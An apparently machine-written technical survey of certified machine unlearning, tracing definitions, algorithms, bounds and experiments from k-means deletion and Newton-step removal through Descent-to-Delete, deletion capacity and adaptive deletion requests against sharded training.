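# What certified deletion can and cannot guarantee: Saeed Sharifi-Malvajerdi's unlearning framework in context

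## The retraining standard and its first two cases: k-means and linear classifiers

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the influence of particular training data from a trained model. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015. Certified deletion is its most demanding branch. It requires the model's operator to be able to prove that the model after a deletion matches, or nearly matches, one that never used the deleted data. Saeed Sharifi-Malvajerdi gave two of its main formulations in papers of 2020 and 2021, written with Seth Neel, Aaron Roth and others. These built on two slightly earlier papers, one about clustering and one about linear classifiers, which proposed definitions of deletion for trained models and showed that it can take far less computation than retraining.

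### Why erasing a record is not enough

The UK Biobank holds genetic and medical records on half a million people, and researchers have trained thousands of classifiers on those records. Participants can withdraw at any time. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the email that one of its authors received when some participants withdrew.

Deleting those people's records from a database is easy, but it doesn't change the classifiers. Training uses each record to make small adjustments to a model's parameters, and those adjustments remain after the record is deleted. Their influence can be significant. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) cites earlier work that extracted information about specific training records from models trained in standard ways. The influence can also outlast the model if the operator uses it to train the next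 one.

An operator can always remove the influence of deleted records by discarding the model and training a new one from scratch on the records that remain. Under the retraining standard, a model should therefore look, after a deletion, as if it had been retrained this way. The standard concerns only the influence of the deleted records. If a hundred other patients' records support the same pattern, a retrained model will contain it, so the model after deletion may contain it too.

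Large models can take weeks to retrain, and deletion requests may arrive one at a time for as long as the model is in service. The goal of certified deletion is to get the same outcome as retraining with less computation.

### How close is close enough

Training usually involves chance, such as random starting points or deliberately added noise, so two runs on the same data can give two different models. The comparison therefore has to be between distributions of models. Let X be the model after deletion and Y the model after retraining. The two are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set S of possible models,

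P(X ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(Y ∈ S) + δ, and P(Y ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(X ∈ S) + δ.

Suppose the model has a 1% probability of rejecting a particular loan application under retraining. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001, the probability of rejection after deletion is at most 2.718 times 1%, plus one in a million, or about 2.72%. The second inequality gives a minimum of about 0.37%. The same parameters allow a much wider range for an event with probability 50% under retraining, from about 18% to about 82% after deletion. At ε = 0.1, the probability of the 1% event can rise only to about 1.11%. When both parameters are zero, the two distributions are equal and the deletion is exact.

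Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, note that enough random noise turns any training algorithm into a certified one, though the noise may also erase what the model learned from the remaining records. A certificate of this kind therefore means little without a figure for the accuracy lost.

The two inequalities come from differential privacy, a guarantee that training gives nearly the same distribution of outputs whether or not the data include any one record. A differentially private model needs no deletion procedure, at least for a few requests, because no single record had much influence on it. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, observe that a model can allow easy deletion without being private. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, is not private because it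 stores its training records and looks up the closest one, but deleting a record from it is trivial. They place certified deletion between retraining, which is slow but loses no accuracy, and differential privacy, which needs no deletion step but usually lowers accuracy considerably. Ginart and colleagues add that an operator who relies on privacy alone must decide at training time how many deletions the noise has to cover, and covering more can take much more noise.

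### Exact deletion for k-means

Ginart and colleagues gave the first definition of deletion that applies to randomized algorithms. Let A(D) denote the model that algorithm A produces from dataset D, and D₋ᵢ the dataset without record i. A procedure R is a deletion operation for A if R(D, A(D), i) has the same distribution as A(D₋ᵢ) for every dataset D and record i. This is exact deletion, though R and retraining on D₋ᵢ can return different models on any given run.

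Retraining trivially meets the definition, so the only difficulty is meeting it with less computation. The definition does not guarantee privacy. Ginart and colleagues note that even an operation that "outputs the entire dataset in the clear" could support deletion, since after a request it can output the dataset without that record. Someone who copies the model before a deletion and compares it with the model afterwards may learn a great deal about the deleted record, and Neel and colleagues stress that standard deletion guarantees do not prevent this.

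The test case was k-means, which treats records as points in d-dimensional space and sorts them into k clusters. The usual procedure (Lloyd's algorithm) starts from k provisional centres, assigns each record to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its records, and repeats. The final centres are the model. Every record contributes to some average, so deleting one shifts a centre slightly, which may reassign other records and shift the centres further in later rounds.

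Quantized k-means blocks this chain by rounding. After each iteration, the algorithm moves every centre to the nearest point of a regular lattice with a random offset, and stores the intermediate results. When a deletion request arrives, it checks whether any rounded centre would have been different without the record. It retrains if so, or if the record was one of the initial centres. Otherwise it keeps the model and corrects only the stored averages.

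The check usually succeeds because removing one record from a large cluster barely moves its average. In a cluster of 10,000 records with coordinates between 0 and 1, one removal moves each coordinate of the average by at most about 0.0001. With a lattice spacing of 0.01, the chance that a given coordinate crosses a rounding boundary is at most about 1 in 100. In ten dimensions, the chance that any coordinate crosses is still at most about 1 in 10, but in several hundred dimensions this bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. In the paper's theorem, the expected time for m deletions in d dimensions grows as m² · d^(5/2) divided by the lattice spacing, and for a fixed number of deletions it does not grow with the size of the dataset. *Machine Unlearning of Federated Clusters* (2022) presents a later k-means method whose bound on removal time grows only in proportion to d.

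Divide-and-conquer k-means scatters the records at random over the leaves of a tree, clusters each leaf separately, and then clusters the resulting centres at the root. A deletion affects one leaf, so the algorithm recomputes only that leaf and the path from it to the root. With a million records in 1,000 leaves, a deletion requires reclustering about 1,000 records and then the centres from all 1,000 leaves. The proof of exactness assumes that deletion requests do not depend on how the records were assigned to leaves, and an adversary who can see the tree can violate that assumption.

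Ginart and colleagues trained each method once on six datasets and then sent it 1,000 randomly chosen deletion requests. Speed-up in the table is relative to full retraining after every request. Added loss is the increase in the k-means objective (the sum of squared distances from records to their centres) over ordinary k-means.

| Dataset | Records | Dimensions | Quantized: speed-up | Quantized: added loss | Divide-and-conquer: speed-up | Divide-and-conquer: added loss |
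|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celltype | 12,009 | 10 | 163× | 16% | 16× | 44% |
| Covtype | 15,120 | 52 | 13× | 3% | 13× | 2% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 784 | 2.2× | 11% | 25× | 1% |
| Postures | 74,975 | 15 | 64× | 1% | 23× | 3% |
| Gaussian (synthetic) | 100,000 | 25 | 526× | 2% | 34× | 0.3% |
| Botnet | 1,018,298 | 115 | 584× | 2% | 71× | 12% |

The paper's headline figure, an average speed-up of more than 100 times, is accurate but not very informative, because the results varied widely. Quantized k-means was 584 times faster than retraining on Botnet but only 2.2 times faster on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The theory predicts roughly this gap, since the factor d^(5/2) alone is about 120 times larger for MNIST than for Botnet. Divide-and-conquer k-means was more consistent, between 13 and 71 times faster than retraining, but its clusters on Celltype were markedly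 worse. The 1,000 deletions were also a light load, less than a tenth of each dataset, and in the theorem for quantized k-means the computation per deletion rises with the number of deletions.

### Linear classifiers and the Newton update

Rounding works for k-means because its parameters are averages of many records. A classifier's parameters solve an optimization problem in which every record influences every parameter. In a paper first posted in 2019, Guo and colleagues, then at Cornell University and Facebook AI Research, therefore gave up exactness. Their "certified removal" requires the model after deletion to be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from a retrained one.

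Their method needs a convex loss. The loss is the function of the parameters that training minimizes, and it is convex if it never curves downward, which makes any local minimum a global one. A strongly convex loss curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount, so it has only one minimum. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, has a convex loss, and adding a penalty on large weights makes it strongly convex. "The retrained model" is then a single point, and the remaining question is how much computation the operator needs to get near it.

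Guo and colleagues minimize the sum of the losses on the n records plus a penalty (λn/2)‖w‖², where w is the vector of weights. At the trained weights w*, the gradient of this total is zero. Take away one record, and the gradient of what remains is −Δ, where Δ is the contribution of that record and its share of the penalty. The Newton update approximates the remaining loss by a quadratic bowl with the same slope and curvature at w*, and jumps straight to the bottom:

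w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ,

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the remaining loss. For least-squares regression the loss really is a quadratic bowl, so one jump lands on the retrained model and the deletion is exact. For logistic regression the jump lands slightly off, and a small gradient is left over. Guo and colleagues bound the length of this residual by a quantity proportional to 1/(λ²(n − 1)), so it shrinks as the dataset grows.

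Getting close to the retrained model is not enough to hide a deleted record. "Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a regression with d records, where record i has a 1 in position i, zeros elsewhere, and the target value i. Weight i depends only on record i, so it is non-zero if that record was in the training data and exactly zero if it was not. If an approximate deletion shrinks the weight to 0.001, the parameters are very close to the retrained ones, but anyone who looks at them can see that the record was there.

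To hide the residual, the operator adds noise before training rather than after deletion. It draws a random vector b, keeps it secret, and adds the term bᵀw to the loss. If a later Newton update leaves a residual gradient u, the resulting weights are the exact minimum of the same loss with noise b − u. As long as b and b − u were about equally likely to be drawn, an observer who does not know b cannot tell whether the operator deleted imperfectly with noise b or retrained perfectly with noise b − u. The closer the two likelihoods are, the smaller ε is.

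The noise can hide only a limited total residual, and residuals add up over successive deletions. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the certificate holds while the total stays within a removal budget of σε/c, where c is about 4.4 at δ = 0.0001. The algorithm adds a computed bound for each deletion to a running total, and once the total passes the budget, the operator has to retrain with fresh noise. Some records use more of the budget than others. In a test on telling handwritten 3s from 8s, oddly shaped digits had the largest updates and typical ones the smallest. Deleting a person with unusual data, who may have the most reason to ask, therefore uses more of the budget. A larger σ or λ allows more deletions before retraining but reduces accuracy. Neel and colleagues class both this method and the k-means deletion as "weak" unlearning, because computation or error grows with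 the number of requests.

Guo and colleagues tested their method on a million images in ten categories from LSUN, a set of photographs of scenes, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001. Accuracy fell from 88.6% for an ordinary model to 83.3% for one that could handle over 10,000 removals before retraining. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for training. Five points of accuracy is a real loss for being able to delete about 1% of the data without retraining, but an operator who expects fewer requests can add less noise and lose less accuracy.

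These times and accuracies are for a linear classifier on top of a neural network. The network turns each photograph into a list of numbers (its features), which the classifier takes as input. The Newton update changes only the classifier. For LSUN, the features came from a network trained on a billion Instagram images and then adjusted on ImageNet, a standard image collection. Guo and colleagues treat such data as public, meaning they assume nobody will ask for its removal, and the certificate offers no guarantee to people whose photographs were among the billion.

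If the features come from private data, the network that produces them must be differentially private, and the ε and δ of the two stages add up. Guo and colleagues tested this on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits from street photographs, with models that had to support ten removals. At ε of about 0.1, a network trained entirely with differential privacy reached 22.7% accuracy, compared with around 10% for random guessing. A private feature network with a removable linear layer on top reached 71.2%. The last layer can partly correct for noisy features and needs much less noise of its own. Removal took 0.27 seconds, while retraining the network took more than an hour and a half.

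The 22.7% figure is out of date as a measure of what private training can do. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes what was then the largest open-weight language model trained from the start with differential privacy, and tests detected no memorized training text in it. The paper still reports that privately trained models are less useful than ordinary ones. Guo and colleagues list models with non-convex losses as unsupported by their deletion method, which rules out using it to delete records from the network itself.

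### When parameters are as many as records

The analysis of the single Newton step works best when records far outnumber parameters. The penalty in Guo and colleagues' loss also grows with the number of records n, which keeps the loss steeply curved however large the dataset becomes. In *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) found that one step is not enough to delete even a single record when the number of parameters p grows in proportion to n and the penalty stays fixed.

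The reason is the amount of noise. Let r be the distance between the weights after the Newton steps and the retrained weights. Zou and colleagues add Laplace noise after the update, and to certify deletion with δ = 0 the noise vector needs a length of about pr/ε. Its effect on a prediction is about 1/√n times that length, so with p close to n and ε fixed, the effect is about √n · r. After one step, r is of order 1/√n (ignoring logarithmic factors), so the damage to predictions does not shrink as n grows. A second step reduces r to order 1/n, which allows far less noise, and the damage then shrinks as 1/√n.

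Several of the same researchers qualified this result five months later. In *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025) replaced the Laplace noise with Gaussian noise, whose length grows with √p instead of p, and found that one step is enough. In simulations with equal numbers of records and parameters, from 500 to 5,000, the one-step Laplace method's prediction error stayed flat, while the Gaussian method's fell roughly as 1/√p. They attributed the apparent need for a second step to the earlier definition, which fits poorly with the noise.

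Their own definition gives ε a different meaning. It requires that telling deletion from retraining be at least as hard as telling whether a number was drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean ε, both with variance 1. At ε = 1, an event with probability 1% under retraining can have a probability of up to about 9.2% after deletion, compared with 2.72% under the (ε, δ) definition with δ at one in a million. Part of the Gaussian method's advantage at equal ε therefore comes from its weaker guarantee.

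It is only part of the advantage. Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, returned to the ordinary (ε, δ) definition, with δ above zero and Gaussian noise, and studied successive deletions that together remove a fixed share of the dataset. One Newton step per deletion is enough if the operator privately keeps the noise-free model as the starting point for the next deletion and certifies each published model separately. Certifying the whole published sequence takes two steps per deletion. An operator who keeps only the published, noisy models needs two steps for separate certificates and three for the sequence. On an ill-conditioned test problem with 1,200 records and 300 parameters, gradient descent took at least 125 times as much computation as their Newton method to certify the sequence. The proofs assume a convex model, normally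 distributed features, and a deletion order fixed without regard to the data.

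## Deletion by gradient descent, and deletion that keeps a model accurate on new data

Guo and colleagues' certificate lasts until its noise budget runs out, and then the operator has to retrain. In 2020, Neel and colleagues gave the first deletion method that can handle an endless sequence of requests without the error or the computation per request growing as requests accumulate.

Sharifi-Malvajerdi studies machine learning under ethical and social constraints, chiefly fairness, privacy and data deletion, and was then a doctoral student of Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth at the University of Pennsylvania. After holding a research post at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC) from 2022 to 2025, Sharifi-Malvajerdi joined Morgan Stanley's machine learning research team, according to TTIC's *Research Assistant Professor Alumni* page.

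### Updates, publishing and secret state

Neel and colleagues consider a stream of updates, each adding or deleting one record. The stream can be any length, as long as the dataset never shrinks below half its original size. The operator must finish each update before the next one arrives.

"Descent-to-Delete" separates the model the operator computes from the model the public sees. A publishing function turns the first into the second, and in the paper's algorithms it does this by adding random noise. After every update, the published model must be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from the one the operator would have published after retraining on the current records.

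The noise-free model is the best starting point for the next update, but it may carry traces of deleted records that only the noise hides. If the operator keeps it privately, it is secret state, and the guarantee does not hold against anyone who steals or inspects it. Neel and colleagues call an algorithm "perfect" if it needs no secret state, so the operator can save the published model alone. A perfect algorithm's deletion can still be approximate, with ε above zero.

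They also distinguish strong from weak unlearning. In a strong algorithm, the error does not depend on how many updates came before, and the computation for the i-th update grows no faster than log i. In a weak one, the computation grows as a power of i, or the error grows that way if the operator holds the computation fixed.

### Gradient steps, then noise

The basic algorithm is gradient descent followed by added noise. When an update arrives, the operator changes the dataset and, starting from the last saved model, takes a fixed number I of gradient steps on the new data. Each step moves the parameters a short way in the direction that reduces the average loss fastest. The operator saves the result, adds independent Gaussian noise to every coordinate of a copy, and publishes the copy. Initial training works the same way but starts from an arbitrary point and takes more steps.

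The analysis uses three constants. L limits how fast the loss on one record can change as the parameters move. The curvature of the loss lies between m and M everywhere, and m is positive because the loss is strongly convex.

One record contributes at most L/n to the average gradient of such a loss, and because the loss has curvature of at least m, a small change in the gradient can shift the minimum only slightly. Neel and colleagues bound the shift by 2L/(mn). They use 4L/(mn) in the rest of the proof because the dataset may shrink to half its size.

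Gradient descent then closes most of the gap. With a suitable step size, every step multiplies the distance to the minimum by at most

γ = (M − m)/(M + m).

After I steps, the distance has shrunk by a factor of γ^I. If the old model was within a distance e of the old minimum, the new model is within γ^I · (e + 4L/(mn)) of the new one. The error therefore stays at or below the level at which the two effects balance:

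e = (4L/(mn)) · γ^I/(1 − γ^I).

With L = 1, m = 0.1, M = 1 and n = 10,000, γ is about 0.82, so ten steps shrink the distance to the minimum to 13% of its starting value. The balancing level is about 0.0006. A deletion can shift the minimum by up to 0.004, which leaves the old model at most 0.0046 from the new minimum, and ten steps bring it back to within about 0.0006. This holds no matter how many deletions came before.

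A retrained model also lies within this distance of the minimum, so the two can differ by at most 2e, or about 0.0012. The noise has to hide that difference. Its standard deviation in each coordinate is

σ = 4√2 · Lγ^I / [mn(1 − γ^I)(√(ln(1/δ) + ε) − √(ln(1/δ)))].

At ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001, ten steps per deletion require noise of about 0.0066 per coordinate, and twenty require about 0.0008. In a model with 100 parameters, the noise raises the average training loss by at most about 0.002 with ten steps and 0.00003 with twenty. Doubling the computation makes the bound on the added loss about 70 times smaller.

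If the parameter space has a diameter of 10 and the model has 100 parameters, a deletion takes ten steps, compared with about 25 for retraining from scratch to similar accuracy. The 25 steps are enough for an operator who adds no noise to get within about 0.066 of the minimum, which is the total distance the noise moves the published model. Comparing deletion with initial training, which takes about 53 steps, would overstate the speedup. The actual speedup is a factor of 2.5, and it grows only logarithmically with the size of the dataset. Every gradient step also reads every record, so a deletion from a dataset ten times as large takes ten times as long.

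Without secret state, each deletion takes more gradient steps, because the operator has to start from the published model and first undo its noise. Neel and colleagues prove that the same algorithm still works if it takes enough steps. In the example with 100 parameters, their theorem requires about 49 steps for the first deletion and 52 for the millionth. The noise is then very small, about 0.0001 per coordinate, but retraining without noise would reach the same accuracy in about 46 steps, so for small datasets the algorithm saves steps only if it keeps secret state. With a million records instead of 10,000, retraining would take 69 steps, while the algorithm without secret state would still take 49.

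The paper also has a version for models with many parameters. It draws a random sample of the records with replacement, splits it into parts, trains a model on each part, and publishes the average of the models with noise added. A deletion usually affects only a few parts. With 10,000 sampled records in 100 parts, one gradient step on the whole dataset takes as much computation as 100 steps on one part. When the operator deletes a record, they replace its copies with random draws from the remaining records, so the sample still looks like a fresh one. Averaging adds an error of order 1/n, so this version is better only when the number of parameters is large enough for the noise to matter more. Its proof also assumes that deletion requests do not depend on information from earlier models, an assumption the basic algorithm does not need.

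### Without strong convexity

A convex loss may have a flat bottom, in which case deleting one record can shift the minimum a long way, and the bound 2L/(mn) is useless because m is zero. Neel and colleagues add curvature with a penalty (m/2)‖θ‖², where θ is the vector of parameters. A larger penalty makes the minimum more stable, so the operator needs less noise, but it also moves the model further from the minimum of the original loss.

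Even with the best choice of m, much of the accuracy is lost. Ten times as many records reduce the bound on the error by a factor of 100 for a strongly convex loss, but by a factor of only about 2.5 for a merely convex one. Doubling the number of steps lowers the convex bound by only a quarter. If the operator accepts weak unlearning, the bound falls somewhat faster as n grows, but the number of steps for the i-th deletion then grows as i², so the hundredth deletion takes 10,000 times as many steps as the first. Neel and colleagues found no useful algorithm without secret state for this case.

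### Old errors and old copies of the model

Guo and colleagues' method is weak because each Newton update uses only the gradient of the deleted record and leaves the residual error from earlier updates in place. Gradient descent uses the gradient of the loss on all the remaining data, which reflects that leftover error, so each round shrinks the old error as well as the new.

The two methods also differ in what they reveal to someone who saved the model before a deletion and compares it with the model afterwards. Guo and colleagues add no fresh noise at deletion, so both models contain the same noise. Comparing them cancels most of it and leaves the Newton update, which depends directly on the deleted record.

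Neel and colleagues add fresh noise each time they publish a model, so the noise does not cancel when an observer compares two published models. They state that the pair of models before and after a deletion is (2ε, 2δ)-differentially private, which would leave an observer with little evidence about whether the deleted record was ever in the data.

Fresh noise helps, but their formula for σ does not support this claim in general. It scales the noise to the error that remains after I steps, which shrinks towards zero as I grows. Privacy requires noise scaled to how far one record can shift the minimum, and more gradient steps do not reduce that. In the worked example, the bound on the shift is 0.002. The noise is more than three times this bound after ten steps, but less than half of it after twenty. With many more steps, the operator would publish the exact minimum with almost no noise. To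 make even a single published model differentially private at ε = 1, the operator would need noise of about 0.011 per coordinate, however many steps it took. An operator who wants both guarantees therefore loses the accuracy that extra steps would otherwise provide.

### Error on new data

All of this concerns training error, but users of a model care about its error on new data. A deletion can meet the retraining standard exactly and still make that error worse. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021) show this with coin tosses in *Remember What You Want to Forget*.

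Suppose each record is a fair coin toss, 1 or 0, and the model is a single number w that predicts a new toss. With squared error, the best value is 1/2, and any other w has an excess error of (w − 1/2)². Training sets w to the average of the records. Exact deletion is easy because the operator can subtract the deleted records from the stored total and divide by the number left.

If half of 600 records are ones and 100 people, all of whom tossed a one, ask for deletion, the average of the remaining records is 200/500 = 0.4, and the excess error is 0.01. In general, deleting k ones from a balanced sample of n gives an excess error of (k/(2(n − k)))², which is at most 0.01 as long as k is no more than n/6. This ignores the sampling error that would be there anyway. An operator who ignored the requests would keep w at 1/2, but the model would still depend on the records people asked to delete.

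The failure depends on which people left, and no algorithm can avoid it altogether. Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some strongly convex losses, every certified deletion method fails when it must delete more than a fixed share of the records, even if it can use all the remaining ones. This is a worst-case result. If the people who ask for deletion are a random sample, losing a sixth of the records hardly matters.

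They define deletion capacity as the largest number of records an operator can delete, no matter which ones, while the expected error on new data stays within 0.01 of the best possible.

### Deleting without the rest of the data

Neel and colleagues' algorithm and Guo and colleagues' algorithm both need every remaining record at each deletion. An operator may not want to store raw personal data for years just to be able to delete some of it, and the law may not allow it. Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm lets the operator discard the training data and keep the trained model and the Hessian of the average loss. For a model with d parameters, the Hessian has d² entries, regardless of the number of records. People who want their records deleted include those records with the request.

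The algorithm subtracts the deleted records' contribution from the stored Hessian, takes one Newton step to cancel their influence on the parameters, and adds Gaussian noise. The Hessian is small for a model with 1,000 parameters, with about a million entries, but it would have 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters.

Their definition of deletion also differs from the earlier ones by comparing two runs of the deletion algorithm. In one, the operator trains on all the records and then deletes a set U. In the other, the operator trains without U and then runs the same algorithm on an empty request. The two results must be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable. Since only the deletion algorithm adds noise, the model in use before the first request can be an ordinary one with no loss of accuracy, whereas Guo and colleagues must add noise before training. However, anyone who saved that first model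 has a noise-free copy to compare with later ones.

### How many records an operator can delete

Sekhari and colleagues proved that an algorithm that uses the deleted records can delete more of them than one that relies on differential privacy alone.

Deleting k of n records shifts the minimum by a distance of order k/n, and a private model needs enough noise to hide the whole shift. A Newton step corrects most of the shift and leaves an error of order (k/n)², so the deletion algorithm needs only enough noise to hide that error. In d dimensions, the length of the noise vector is √d times the noise per coordinate. To keep error on new data within a fixed margin, √d · k/n must be bounded for the private model, and √d · (k/n)² for the Newton step. The deletion capacity is therefore of order n/d^(1/2) for the private model and n/d^(1/4) for the Newton step, up to constants and logarithms.

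With 10,000 parameters, the second expression is ten times the first. The number of deletions the proof guarantees can be much smaller than either formula suggests. For a million records, n/d^(1/4) is 100,000, but the paper's error bound also has the cube of the minimum curvature in a denominator. If that curvature is 0.1, δ is 0.000001, and ε, the other constants of the loss and the bound's unstated constant are all 1, the bound reaches 0.01 after about 120 deletions. The true capacity may be far higher than this guarantee.

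Huang and Canonne (2023) showed in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* that, for a convex loss, an algorithm that stores nothing about the training set except the model can delete on the order of nεα/√(d log(1/δ)) records, where α is the allowed margin of error. No such algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor, so a tighter analysis of private methods would not close the gap that Sekhari and colleagues found. Huang and Canonne also point out that storing extra data to help with deletion gives an intruder more to steal.

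Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm handles a single batch of deletions. An operator could rerun it for each new request, but would have to invert a new d × d matrix every time. Suriyakumar and Wilson (2022), in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal*, avoid this by reusing the inverse from the original model. Their method handles requests as they arrive, and the work per deletion grows as d² instead of d³, with the same guaranteed deletion capacity.

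Suriyakumar and Wilson also found a gap in every approximate deletion method published up to then. Operators usually choose settings such as the penalty weight by cross-validation, which means training with several values on parts of the data and keeping the one that does best on the rest. The records later deleted were used in that choice. Retraining from scratch would repeat the choice without them and might arrive at a different value, but the deletion algorithms keep the old one. Suriyakumar and Wilson prove that the certificates can then fail. An operator can avoid the problem by fixing the settings in advance or choosing them on data that nobody will ask to delete.

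### The four frameworks compared

| | What is compared | Loss assumptions | Data needed at deletion | What is bounded | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ginart and colleagues | Model after deletion and retrained model; distributions must be equal | None on convexity; k-means only | Stored intermediate results; remaining records when part or all of the model needs recomputing | Expected computation | Computation per deletion grows with the number of deletions |
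| Guo and colleagues | Model after Newton update and retrained model, within (ε, δ) | Convex loss with a strongly convex penalty; linear models | All remaining records | Residual gradient | Residuals add up until the operator must retrain |
| Neel and colleagues | Published model after any sequence of updates and published retrained model, within (ε, δ) | Smooth and strongly convex; convex at a large cost in accuracy | All remaining records | Training error and computation per update | Every gradient step reads the whole dataset; the largest savings need secret state |
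| Sekhari and colleagues | Deletion algorithm on a real request and on an empty one, within (ε, δ) | Convex, with a Hessian that changes gradually | Deleted records and a stored d × d matrix | Error on new data | One batch of deletions |

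## Neural networks and deletion requests that depend on the model

The certificates for convex models all rely on the fact that deleting a record moves the minimum only a short distance, and the operator can calculate the maximum distance in advance. A neural network's loss is non-convex, with many separate minima, and a single record can determine which one training reaches.

A loss function with one parameter can have two equally deep minima, at −1 and 1, with training starting on the ridge between them, at 0. If the records together make the loss slope very slightly down toward 1 at that point, training ends at 1. If removing one record reverses that slope, retraining without it ends at −1. The two models are 2 apart, however large the dataset is. Noise large enough to hide that distance would also hide what the model had learned. Most deletions don't have this effect, but a certificate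 has to cover the ones that do.

### Sharded training

SISA (Bourtoule and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by retraining part of the model exactly. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) describes the method as splitting the records at random into k shards, training a separate model on each, and combining their predictions, for example by majority vote. To delete a record, the operator retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The method assumes nothing about the loss, so it works with any kind of neural network. With ten equal shards, a deletion takes about a tenth of the computation of full retraining, but each model learns from only a tenth of the data.

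The deletion is exact as long as requests do not depend on how the operator split the records. Removing one record from a random split of 1,000 leaves a random split of the other 999.

### Requests that respond to the model

People may want their data deleted because of what a model reveals about them. If security researchers publish an attack that identifies some of the people in the training data, those people are more likely to ask for deletion. Requests that depend on the model in this way are called adaptive. Gupta and colleagues, including Sharifi-Malvajerdi, Neel and Roth, were the first to give deletion guarantees designed for them.

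They model the public as a requester, which can be any rule that looks at everything published so far and picks the next record to add or delete. Let X be the full collection of models after a deletion and Y the collection after retraining. A method satisfies (α, β, γ)-unlearning if, for every dataset, every requester and every step, the following holds with probability at least 1 − γ over the sequence of requests: for every set E of possible outcomes,

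P(X ∈ E | the requests so far) ≤ e^α · P(Y ∈ E) + β.

Here α and β play the roles of ε and δ, and γ allows the guarantee to fail for a small share of request sequences. The inequality is one-sided because Gupta and colleagues want to rule out results that would give an observer strong evidence that the operator did not retrain, but do not object to results that suggest the operator did.

A simple example shows that SISA fails this definition badly. Every record in a dataset appears twice. The operator splits the records at random into three shards, and each shard's model is a lookup table that returns the right label for records in its shard and "don't know" for all others. The three models vote. If a record's two copies are in different shards, two models return the right label and the vote is correct. If both copies are in the same shard, "don't know" wins two to one. The copies land in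 different shards two times out of three, so accuracy on the training records is about two thirds.

Now suppose that all the people whose records the vote classifies correctly, and only those people, ask for deletion. Each remaining pair is in a single shard, so accuracy on the remaining records is zero. Full retraining would split the records again and bring accuracy back to about two thirds. If there were 30 pairs at the start, about ten remain, and the chance that a new split keeps each of the ten pairs within a single shard is 1 in 59,049. After SISA's deletions this outcome is certain, so α would have to be about 11. With 300 pairs, α would have to be about 110, and no finite α is enough for every dataset.

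The duplicates simplify the example, but the failure does not depend on them. Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 images of handwritten 0s and 1s and a model that copies the label of the nearest stored image, if one is close enough. Deleting 200 or more correctly classified images produced a statistically detectable difference from retraining.

### Hiding the random choices

The attack works because the published votes reveal how the operator split the data. Gupta and colleagues propose publishing only outputs that are differentially private with respect to the algorithm's random choices. These outputs may reveal a lot about the training records, which ordinary differential privacy would protect, but very little about which shard each record went to.

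Their theorem converts any guarantee that holds for fixed requests into one that holds for adaptive requests. The requester sees only the published outputs, so the requests carry little information about the random choices. Knowing every request therefore barely changes which splits are likely, which reduces the analysis to the case of fixed requests.

To apply the theorem to sharding, they put each record into each shard independently with probability 1/k. A record can then land in several shards or in none, and with ten shards about 35% of records go unused. If the published outputs are (ε, δ)-differentially private in the choices made for the k shards, the guarantee has

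α = O(ε²k + k√(δ/ε)) and β = γ = O(√(e^(−ε²k) + k√(δ/ε))).

A small β requires a large ε²k, which increases α. If the unstated constants were 1, a β of 0.01 would require an α of about 9.2, which allows an event to be about 10,000 times as likely after deletion as after retraining. Adding shards would not help. Predictions also use up the privacy budget. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.000001 overall, and a privacy loss of 0.01 per prediction, the operator can answer only 22 queries before retraining everything.

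Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that in most realistic settings their constants "will not give useful parameters". They also warn that companies could advertise deletion guarantees with parameters so large that the guarantees mean little, and recommend that anyone using such guarantees in a product publish the parameters.

They then tested whether much less noise would help in practice. They trained ensembles of convolutional networks, with two or six shards, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects and animals) and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing). This time the attacker could see every model. Networks tend to be overconfident about images they trained on, so the attacker guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose model was most confident in its correct label. The attacker then deleted every image assigned to the first half of the shards and checked whether the models from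 those shards had become less accurate than the others. If the models had been fully retrained, this would happen 50% of the time, by symmetry. They ran 300 trials for each setting, with and without noise in the training gradients.

| Dataset | Shards | Targeted models worse, no noise (95% interval) | Targeted models worse, most noise (95% interval) | Accuracy after deletion, no noise | Accuracy after deletion, most noise |
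|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 89–95% | 49–60% | 50.7% | 45.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 95–99% | 49–61% | 44.8% | 39.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 82–90% | 48–59% | 84.9% | 81.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 98–100% | 50–61% | 82.6% | 76.3% |
| MNIST | 6 | 85–92% | 49–61% | 97.3% | 91.3% |
| MNIST | 2 | 93–98% | 50–61% | 96.2% | 94.9% |

Modest noise weakened the attack a great deal but did not quite stop it. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the noise breaks the attack, since every interval in the fourth column includes 50%. But all six intervals are centred above 50%, and pooled, they imply that the targeted models did worse in about 55% of 1,800 trials, which would very rarely happen by chance. A better attack might have a larger effect despite the noise.

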